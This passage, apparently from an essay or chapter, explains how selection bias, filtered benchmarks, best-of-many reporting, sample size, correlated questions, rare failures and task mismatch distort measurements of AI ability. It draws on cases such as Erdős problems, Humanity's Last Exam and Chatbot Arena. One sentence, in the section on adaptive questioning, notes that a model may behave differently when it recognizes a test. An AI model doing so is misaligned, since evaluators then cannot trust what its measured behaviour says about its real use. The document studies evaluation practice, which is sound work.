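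High correlations across subjects strengthen the case for one overall number, but they weaken the case for reading a model's scores as a profile of distinct strengths and weaknesses. Kearns points out that scores on one mathematics test should correlate more closely with scores on other mathematics tests than with scores in history or geography. Otherwise the tests give no reason to credit models with a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's median correlations are 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, which is only a modest difference.

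## Who chooses the test inputs and how the choice skews the picture

The correlations between benchmarks come from questions that somebody chose. Most people judge a model from far fewer outputs than a benchmark uses, and they often see those outputs only because somebody found them striking. Treating such examples as typical is an error called selection bias.

### One success in ten

Suppose a model succeeds on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and always does equally well or badly when someone repeats an input. Its apparent success rate depends on which results reach the audience:

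| What the audience sees | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Only the successes | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| A rerun of the inputs the model failed in a trial run | 0 | 900 | 0% |
| Every success and 1 in 50 failures | 100 | 18 | 85% |

If the odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, then

odds among the results shown = true odds × (chance of showing a success / chance of showing a failure)

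In the last row, the true odds are 1/9 and the ratio of the two chances is 50, so multiplying them gives odds of 50/9. People can produce this skew without lying, just by posting clever answers more often than dull ones.

The rerun scores 0% only because the model is perfectly consistent. If it had a 10% chance of success on every input, independently each time, it would score about 10% again on the inputs it had failed. Real models are somewhere in between, so a test built from a model's failures usually makes it look worse than it is but leaves its score above 0%.

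Science had this problem long before AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, but only 44% did when the journal had guaranteed publication whatever the outcome. Researchers may use guaranteed publication for riskier ideas, which would probably explain only part of the gap.

### Unicorns and grape juice

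Tao told Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics* that a big crowd of people really want AI success stories, and an equally big crowd want to dismiss all progress. Both crowds can find evidence for their view in the same model.

The best-known demonstration is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The model wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, wrote code that drew a recognizable unicorn, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers concluded that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. They invented new tasks because GPT-4 might have seen the standard tests in training, and acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

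Critics thought this admission undermined the headline. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies using the research paper format for publicity. Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't check the claims without knowing what was in the training data.

The paper also reports failures. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 small sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with random numbers, and it got 58% right when it answered immediately. The 58% is a success rate for a stated kind of input. Readers can't tell from a single success like the unicorn how many other animals GPT-4 would have drawn equally well.

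People can also select parts of outputs. In September 2020 The Guardian published an essay by GPT-3, with a note explaining that the paper's editors had assembled it from the best parts of eight attempts. Companies also select benchmarks. Mitchell observes in The Yale Review that they usually announce a new system with results on tests where it beats its competitors.

Marcus and Davis selected failures instead. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which they published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, gives examples of GPT-3 continuing short stories badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drinks it and dies.

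Davis put all 157 of his and Marcus's experiments online and explained how they had chosen them. They had designed the experiments to be hard for language models. They had also tried them out on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled reasonably, without recording how many. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these totals were essentially meaningless.

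The warning was right, since nobody can work out GPT-3's success rate without knowing how many stories the AI Dungeon filter removed. The failures still refute any claim that GPT-3 reliably understood everyday situations. GPT-3 also did well on 45% of the stories that remained after a filter meant to remove the ones it could handle. Some of those must have been near the limit of its ability, where a different version of the model or another random sample was enough to change the result.

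Reporting every result removes only part of the skew, because the tester still chooses the questions. In his 2022 test of GPT-3 on nonsense questions, Davis listed every example he ran with his prompt, but he had chosen questions that were "off the beaten track".

### Tests made of failures

Some benchmarks deliberately screen out questions that current models can answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 and later settled on 2,500 questions, written by experts in many subjects. The organizers first tested each question on several leading models and generally sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. GPT-4o, one of the models used in the screening, scored about 3% on the finished exam.

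The organizers had removed most of the questions GPT-4o could answer, so that 3% does not estimate how often it could answer experts' questions in general. They said openly that low scores were part of the design. A test on which every model scores 95% is no use for tracking progress, and this one left plenty of room for scores to rise. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Filtering the test questions can cause part of such a rise. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) describes the general method, in which a tester keeps only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Suppose models X and Y each solve 50 of 100 questions, with 25 solved by both. If the tester keeps the 50 that X fails, X scores 0% and Y scores 50%, though they scored the same on the original set. A model used for filtering is therefore at a disadvantage against one that wasn't, including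 its own successor. The same applies to the impossible requests on which Wu and colleagues tested Opus 4.7.

### Publishing the best of several

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. The site let some companies test unreleased variants privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

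Publishing only the highest-scoring variant raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that luck in the voting gives each score a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart. The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions. The error does shrink if the chosen model keeps collecting votes after its release.

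More votes don't help if the tested model differs from the released one. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the site. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site added it. Similarly, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) recalls that OpenAI claimed a score of over 25% for its o3 model on a set of advanced mathematics problems, while Epoch AI later measured about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, so both figures may be accurate.

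People can also choose among a model's attempts at a single question. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems set by mathematicians and disclosed that people had picked some of them as the best of a few. Picking the best attempt is a fair way to find out whether the model can produce a proof, but it doesn't measure how often a user would get one.

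### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

Mathematics is the most important current example. AI has solved famous open problems in 2026, and for much of the year the public heard about the successes but not how many problems the models had tried.

Tao (2026) explained in January that a person or company whose AI makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to say so, and that a report of failure is less likely to spread on social media. GPT-5.2 Pro had just solved one of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, in The Decoder, reports that Tao called this perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solving one. But in a new database that also recorded failures, the success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent. If the true rate is 1.5% and a success is 100 times as likely as a failure to reach a reader,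 about 60% of the attempts the reader hears about will be successes.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He didn't conclude that the successes were unimportant. More than 600 Erdős problems are open, so solving even one or two percent of them would mean roughly six to twelve solutions.

Tao and three colleagues reported all their results when they tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. A paper about only the 23 improvements would have been accurate, but readers couldn't have told whether they came from 30 attempts or 3,000.

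OpenAI's announcements gradually became more informative. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out the same day that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%. In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't list them. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems.

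The figure of 372 includes only successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier results of this kind as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. A large number of failures wouldn't weaken that conclusion, because nobody produces a long correct proof by luck. But we can't tell from the count alone whether OpenAI tried 400 problems or 400,000.

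The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000 posed, but the success rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give a misleading 18%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family of manuscripts can include companion arguments and alternative proofs.

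The rate could also be too low. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If the model solved minor problems that OpenAI left out, they count toward the 4,000 but not the 372.

The model's 9% success rate is for a list of problems that OpenAI chose, not for open problems in general. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had implied a rate of 45%. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of problems were different, and a gap that large is a good reason to describe the problems when quoting either rate.

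The other 3,600 or so problems are weak evidence of what the model can't do. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, which told the model it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was "open". The model would probably have solved more of them with more attempts or better prompts.

A rate of 9% on open problems is better than it sounds, because mathematicians' own score on the list is zero by construction. The list contains only problems that mathematicians have failed to solve or haven't got around to, much as Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The 9% and the zero therefore don't show that the model is better than mathematicians at mathematics in general. A fair comparison would also need problems that people have solved and the model hasn't.

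The computing time needed per result also depends on the failures. The average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. If the failed problems took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per published result.

### Choosing the problems in advance

In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that people announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They tried to remove this reporting bias by fixing the set of problems before running any model.

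Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that seemed the most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

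Even here the rules affect the count. Astra solved a third problem, but it didn't count because the $405 cost was over budget. With more attempts and money, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three.

Astra's 3% is barely above the one or two percent that Tao reported in January for much older models, but comparing the two figures could understate how much AI improved, because Astra was given harder problems. The January rate covered Erdős problems in general, and the successes were mostly near the easy end. For Astra, Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting problems that people and earlier AI systems had left unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite a proof-searching program that solved nine of 353 Erdős statements. Volunteers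 had in effect chosen that test, because the program tried whatever statements they had already translated into Lean.

Fixing the problems in advance gives an unbiased rate for those problems, but it doesn't make them representative. Bloom calls the selection very personal and subjective, and points out that seven of the 68 are about one of his favorite topics, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

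Testing models on mathematics can also skew the picture. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who compares OpenAI to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results come from a few suitable areas. This is a reasonable warning against assuming equal skill elsewhere. But the strongest evidence unsurprisingly comes from mathematics, where outsiders can best check whether an answer is right.

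### Intelligence in the eye of the evaluator

One response to the influence of whoever picks the questions is to make the questioner part of the claim. Murty and colleagues do this by analogy with randomness. A coin toss is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but someone with sensors and a fast computer could predict it. Computer scientists call a source pseudorandom relative to a class of observers if none of them can tell it from true randomness. Murty and colleagues argue that a claim of intelligence is likewise meaningful only relative to a class of evaluators.

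Their framework has three parts:

- A model g gives a response to each query.
- A capability μ is the standard of comparison. It is a distribution over queries and acceptable responses, so it can itself answer queries.
- An evaluator e asks a series of questions, each of which may depend on the answers so far. It then accepts whatever it has been questioning as the real capability, or rejects it.

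The evaluator's power to tell the two apart is

distinction = |P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ)|

For example, let μ be a sensible adult's answers to questions, and let g be GPT-3 with Lacker's preamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator who asks only ordinary factual questions accepts the adult's answers 95% of the time and GPT-3's 90% of the time, a distinction of 0.05. Another evaluator, who asks how many eyes a blade of grass has, also accepts the adult's answers 95% of the time but never accepts GPT-3's, a distinction of 0.95. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict as long as each is reported with the evaluator used.

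Murty and colleagues think of intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities, so their full definition applies to a training process rather than a finished model. The model and the evaluator each learn from their own examples of a capability. The training process is pseudointelligent if, for any small ε and δ, the distinction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The distinction is the part of this definition that is useful for a pretrained model.

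Comparing the model with μ partly protects it from unfair critics. An evaluator whose questions are so obscure that it rejects everyone has a distinction of zero, since it rejects the adult as often as it rejects GPT-3. The survey that put the car wash question to 10,000 people was a similar check on whether the question was unfair. But the comparison doesn't protect a model from someone who has searched for the few questions that people get right and the model gets wrong.

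Unlike with a fixed test, a developer can't train a model on adaptive follow-ups, because nobody has written them yet. Adaptive questions also find weaknesses faster. Suppose a model fails every question on one topic out of 1,024 and answers all the others correctly. Ten questions on random topics have about a 1% chance of hitting the weak one. If each answer instead revealed which half of the remaining topics included the weak one, ten questions would be enough to locate it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real answers are seldom that informative, but a good examiner does something similar by asking more questions where an answer seems shaky.

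But finding a weakness doesn't show how common it is. This model would score 99.9% if every topic counted equally, yet it would look terrible in a transcript that ended with a string of questions on its worst topic. An examiner who kept returning to its best topics would make it look excellent. The interviewers Sejnowski compared could all adapt their questions, and they still reached very different conclusions. Adaptive questioning therefore replaces the bias of a fixed list with a bias that depends on what the questioner is looking for. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

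Passing is more informative than failing in this setting. A model that passes with a large class of skilled evaluators all trying to expose its weaknesses must do well on every kind of question they know how to find, and adding evaluators can only strengthen that claim. Murty and colleagues argue that testers therefore need more resources as models improve, including more examples of the capability and more computing power. They also argue that a model's evaluation of itself can't support a claim that it is intelligent. They leave open how many examples an evaluator needs to keep up with a given model.

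## What a sample of inputs can establish about the rest

Once a tester fixes an input distribution, a model's average score on it is a definite number. The tester can estimate that number from a fairly small random sample, even though nobody could run the model on every input. It is much harder to say how many examples an evaluator needs when looking for weaknesses.

### How many random inputs are enough

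Let μ be the model's true average score over the input distribution, and let m be its average on n independent random draws. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives

P(|m − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²)

For an error below 0.03 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be at most 0.05 when t is 0.03:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.03²) = 3.689 / 0.0018 ≈ 2,050

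The size of the domain doesn't appear in the formula, so about 2,050 draws are enough whether there are a million possible inputs or 10⁴⁷. But halving the error from 0.03 to 0.015 takes four times as many draws, or about 8,200.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it covers every possible pattern of scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard error, which for right-or-wrong scores is

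standard error = √(m × (1 − m) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. At a score of 90%, about 385 questions give a margin of three points either way. Some well-known tests are smaller. HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 questions, so a score of 85% has a margin of about 5.5 points either way, and many published differences between models are smaller than that.

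When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises testers to analyze the difference on each question instead of comparing the models' average scores. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives one half.) The method helps only when the same questions are hard for both models. It wouldn't help with models A and B, because A is better at proofs and B at puzzles.

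All of these calculations rely on random sampling. Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population, but the people who build benchmarks rarely choose questions that way. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn, so it doesn't correct for biased selection. For example, Humanity's Last Exam left out most of the questions GPT-4o could answer, yet the margin on GPT-4o's 3% score is only about 0.7 points.

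Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the test data should be independent of the model, though they note that some dependence is tolerable with a larger sample. A developer who tests many versions and picks the winner breaks this condition, because the choice depends on the test results. Meta, for example, tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all 27 at once if each is allowed only 1/27 of the 5% chance of error. With about 3,900 draws, less than twice as many as one version needs, there is then at least a 95% chance that every version's average, including the winner's, is within 0.03 of its true value.

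### Questions that resemble each other

The formulas also assume that each question provides new information. Many tests break this assumption by including several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. If a model misunderstands the passage, it will probably get several answers wrong.

Suppose the questions come in groups of k, and scores within a group have correlation ρ. Then n questions are worth about

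n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, nothing is lost. If ρ is 1, each group is worth a single question.

Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without this correction. The last column below squares the ratio between the two and divides the number of questions by it:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected error / uncorrected error | Equivalent independent questions |
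|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

On DROP, a tester who ignored the grouping of questions would report a margin of error about a third of its proper size. The effect varies a lot between tests, so testers have to calculate it for each one. Grouping also matters for Mirzadeh and colleagues' 5,000 questions, which are 50 versions each of 100 word problems. They are good evidence about how a model handles changes to those 100 problems, but weaker evidence about grade-school problems in general.

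Repeating the same question is an extreme case. A model's answers are partly random, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question K times and averaging reduces this noise:

variance of m = (variance of S(x) between questions + average variance of one attempt / K) / n

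Repeating questions doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering each question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it infinitely many times cuts it by two thirds. Tripling the number of questions would also cut it by two thirds.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. Miller advises against this unless they want to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature. At zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question where its chance was above one half, and its average rises to 75%. The tester would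 get a less noisy score, but for the model at temperature zero rather than at its normal temperature.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A sample large enough to estimate an average can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 0.3%, that chance is still 5% for 1,000 draws, so 1,000 draws without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3% at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. As a rule of thumb, n draws without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure.

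Random sampling is even worse at finding a model's single best or worst answer. An input that makes up a billionth of the distribution has about a 0.0002% chance of appearing among 2,050 draws. A disastrous answer to that input would have almost no effect on the average, though it could matter a great deal to whoever received it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a sample with no failures. They measured how likely each input was to produce the unwanted behavior, instead of recording only whether it did so once. Even if no input in a sample has ever produced it, some come closer than others. As the number of inputs grows, the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way. On the scale

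ψ = −ln(−ln p)

the highest value rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample and extend it. For example, if the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 among 10 inputs and 1 in 100 among 100, the line predicts 1 in 10 among 1,000 and about 1 in 3 among 10,000.

When 900 inputs were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. A factor of ten is still a wide range, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%.

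The method assumes that test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution. That is doubtful when people change their requests in response to the model's behavior, as anyone trying to misuse it will. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of inputs. The ten highest values can also vary a good deal between samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating the probabilities more directly, by sampling the model's internal activity, and suggests using the results in such forecasts.

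### Users who land in the gaps

Even a precise average can mislead if users' inputs come from a different distribution from the test's. Gans argues that users will tend to meet a model's weaknesses more often than a benchmark suggests. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI knows the right answer at certain points, which are scattered at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. Between known points the right answer wanders unpredictably, and the AI guesses by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task x between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

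σ²(x) = (x − a) × (b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so longer gaps have larger errors on average.

Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans sag more the longer they are. Suppose half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

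0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

If the walker considers an average span of up to 6 meters safe, they would cross based on the engineer's figure of 5 but stay off based on their own figure of 6.8. Statisticians call this discrepancy the inspection paradox. The same effect makes buses seem less frequent than the timetable shows, because passengers are more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one.

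In general, the average gap that a randomly placed task falls into is the average of X² divided by the average of X. When known points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ and the average of X² is 2/λ², so the expected gap for a user is

(2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

which is double the average gap. The expected squared error doubles as well, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). Adding more known points at random shortens all the gaps but doesn't change this ratio. Gans takes this as one reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

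In this model, the choice of benchmark also affects which improvements look worthwhile. For example, a bridge might have one 2-meter span and one 8-meter span. A new support in the middle of the long span would cut the walker's average from 6.8 meters to 3.6, while one in the middle of the short span would cut it only to 6.6. But an engineer who counts every span equally would get 3.3 meters in both cases and see no reason to prefer the first support.

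The doubling depends on the questionable assumption that benchmarks sample every gap equally, whatever its length. Nobody could do this on purpose without knowing where the gaps are. If testers instead choose tasks at random from the same line that users draw from, they also land in long gaps more often and measure the same error that users experience. Gans accepts this and recommends such sampling as a remedy.

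Benchmarks may still favor well-covered areas, since benchmark writers and model developers use much of the same public material. But benchmarks made of questions that models failed have the opposite bias. Users may not spread their tasks evenly either. If most of them ask about popular subjects with plenty of training data, they will land in long gaps less often than if their tasks were spread evenly. They can also learn where an AI fails and avoid those tasks.

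In another version of the work, Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, drops the talk of gaps in favor of a more general condition. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization relies most on the tasks that the AI handles worst. More precisely, if u(x) is the weight of task x in the organization's work, b(x) is its weight in the benchmark, and L(x) is the loss on that task, then

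loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ (u(x) − b(x)) × L(x), summed over all tasks x

This is the difference between two weighted means, so it holds for any model. An organization has to look at its own tasks to find out whether the difference is positive or negative.

### Sampling from the inputs that matter

An organization can avoid the mismatch by stating which inputs it cares about and sampling from those. A broadband company could draw 2,050 of last month's customer questions at random, have people score a model's answers, and estimate the average score to within 0.03. This would measure the model's performance on the company's own questions more directly than any public benchmark could.

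The estimate applies to last month's questions, but it is still within 0.08 if 5% of them change. The company also has to assume that its records include the questions it cares about. If customers have learned not to ask a chatbot about complicated faults, those questions will be missing from the sample even though the company wants the new model to handle them.

Results from one organization may not carry over to another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) reports that the same configuration change improved a system's sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. Some of the comparisons used small samples, so part of the difference may be noise.

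### Reweighting a published test

Testing on its own questions may be too expensive for an organization. A cheaper option is to take published scores for each category of question and combine them with the organization's own weights:

reweighted score = Σ u(c) × score(c), summed over all categories c

For example, suppose that a public test has 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about billing and 200 are about faults, while 70% of the company's questions are about faults:

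| | Share of test | Share of company's questions | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Faults | 20% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Published average | | | 84% | 80% |
| Reweighted average | | | 69% | 80% |

G has the higher published average, but H is much better for this company. Gans recommends that providers report performance by category so that organizations can do this calculation.

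Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because G's new average depends mostly on 200 questions about faults. Its 95% margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 5. H's 11-point lead would probably still hold with that wider margin, but a smaller lead might not.

The method also assumes that, within each category, the model does equally well on the test's questions and the company's. The company's faults might be harder to diagnose, and nobody could tell from the published scores. Narrower categories make the assumption safer but leave fewer questions in each. Opus 4.7 did about twice as well on one type of trap as on another, so a single category called "traps" would be too broad. If the test omits a category, no weighting can correct for the omission. When 10% of the company's questions belong to a missing category, the true average could lie anywhere in a range 10 points wide,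 even with perfect data on the rest.

### Reporting the spread of scores

A tester who publishes only an average hides how the scores vary. As with model A's puzzles, an average of 60% could mean the same chance of success on every input, or certain success on some and certain failure on the rest. The tester can tell these apart by giving the model two independent attempts at each input. The share of inputs on which both attempts succeed estimates the average of S(x)², so

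variance of S(x) = share with two successes − (average score)²

Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of attempts overall and gets two independent attempts at each input. If both attempts succeed on 36% of inputs, every input has the same 60% chance of success. If both succeed on 60% of inputs, the model always succeeds on some inputs and always fails on the rest. Most real models will fall between these two cases.

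With enough attempts to measure S(x) accurately on each input, a tester can estimate the whole distribution of scores. A relative of Hoeffding's inequality has the same right-hand side but covers every percentile at once. With 2,050 inputs, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the reported 10th percentile lies between the true 7th and 13th percentiles. This is useful to someone who cares about fairly common poor answers, but it provides little information about the worst one in a million.

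Gans suggests also reporting the worst result among groups of similar tasks. This is sensible, but chance alone makes some group look bad. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 50 topics, and a tester asks 20 questions per topic. The lowest score will typically be about 60%. Retesting the lowest-scoring group with new questions would show whether the weakness is real.

Like an average, a spread describes scores under one input distribution, unlike the generality metric, which compares success rates at different levels of difficulty.

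### Labeling questions by what they demand

Neither an average nor a spread indicates which new inputs a model will get right. If a model scores 80% on a test, the obvious prediction is that it has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by labeling each question with what it requires.

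Written descriptions set out levels from 0 to 5 or more for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together. For example, getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical ability. A 19th label records how hard the answer is to guess. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

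Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the labels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, checked its labeling against human judgments, and then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike an average score, these abilities can be used to explain a failure as well as predict it. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

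The labels help to reconcile conflicting results. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the method, says that one model can score above 90% on undemanding tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on demanding ones. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tests.

For the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model, which took a question's 19 labels and gave a probability of success. They measured how well it separated successes from failures with a quantity called AUROC. Pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

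| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand labels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average score only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The labels did no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. The typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the language model. Training took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialized chip for the language model.

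Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

Predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions. o1 got 84% of the whole set right, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably get more, so the method would need harder questions and higher levels to be informative about them.

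An organization can also use demand labels for reweighting. It could label a sample of its own questions, predict a model's chance of success on each, and average the predictions, without knowing the right answers or running the model on those questions. The calculation is the same as with billing and faults, but with much finer categories. It relies on a similar assumption, that questions with the same labels are about equally hard for the model in both places. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks suggests that this holds only approximately.

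Predicting a model's performance from a question's labels is most likely to fail on the questions that make models look jagged. The car wash puzzle needs no specialist knowledge and hardly any calculation, so its labels would suggest an easy question unless the labeler noticed the trap, yet Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong every time. Rewording a question causes a similar problem. Two versions will usually get the same labels and therefore the same prediction, but Hua and colleagues found that a model may get one right and the other wrong.
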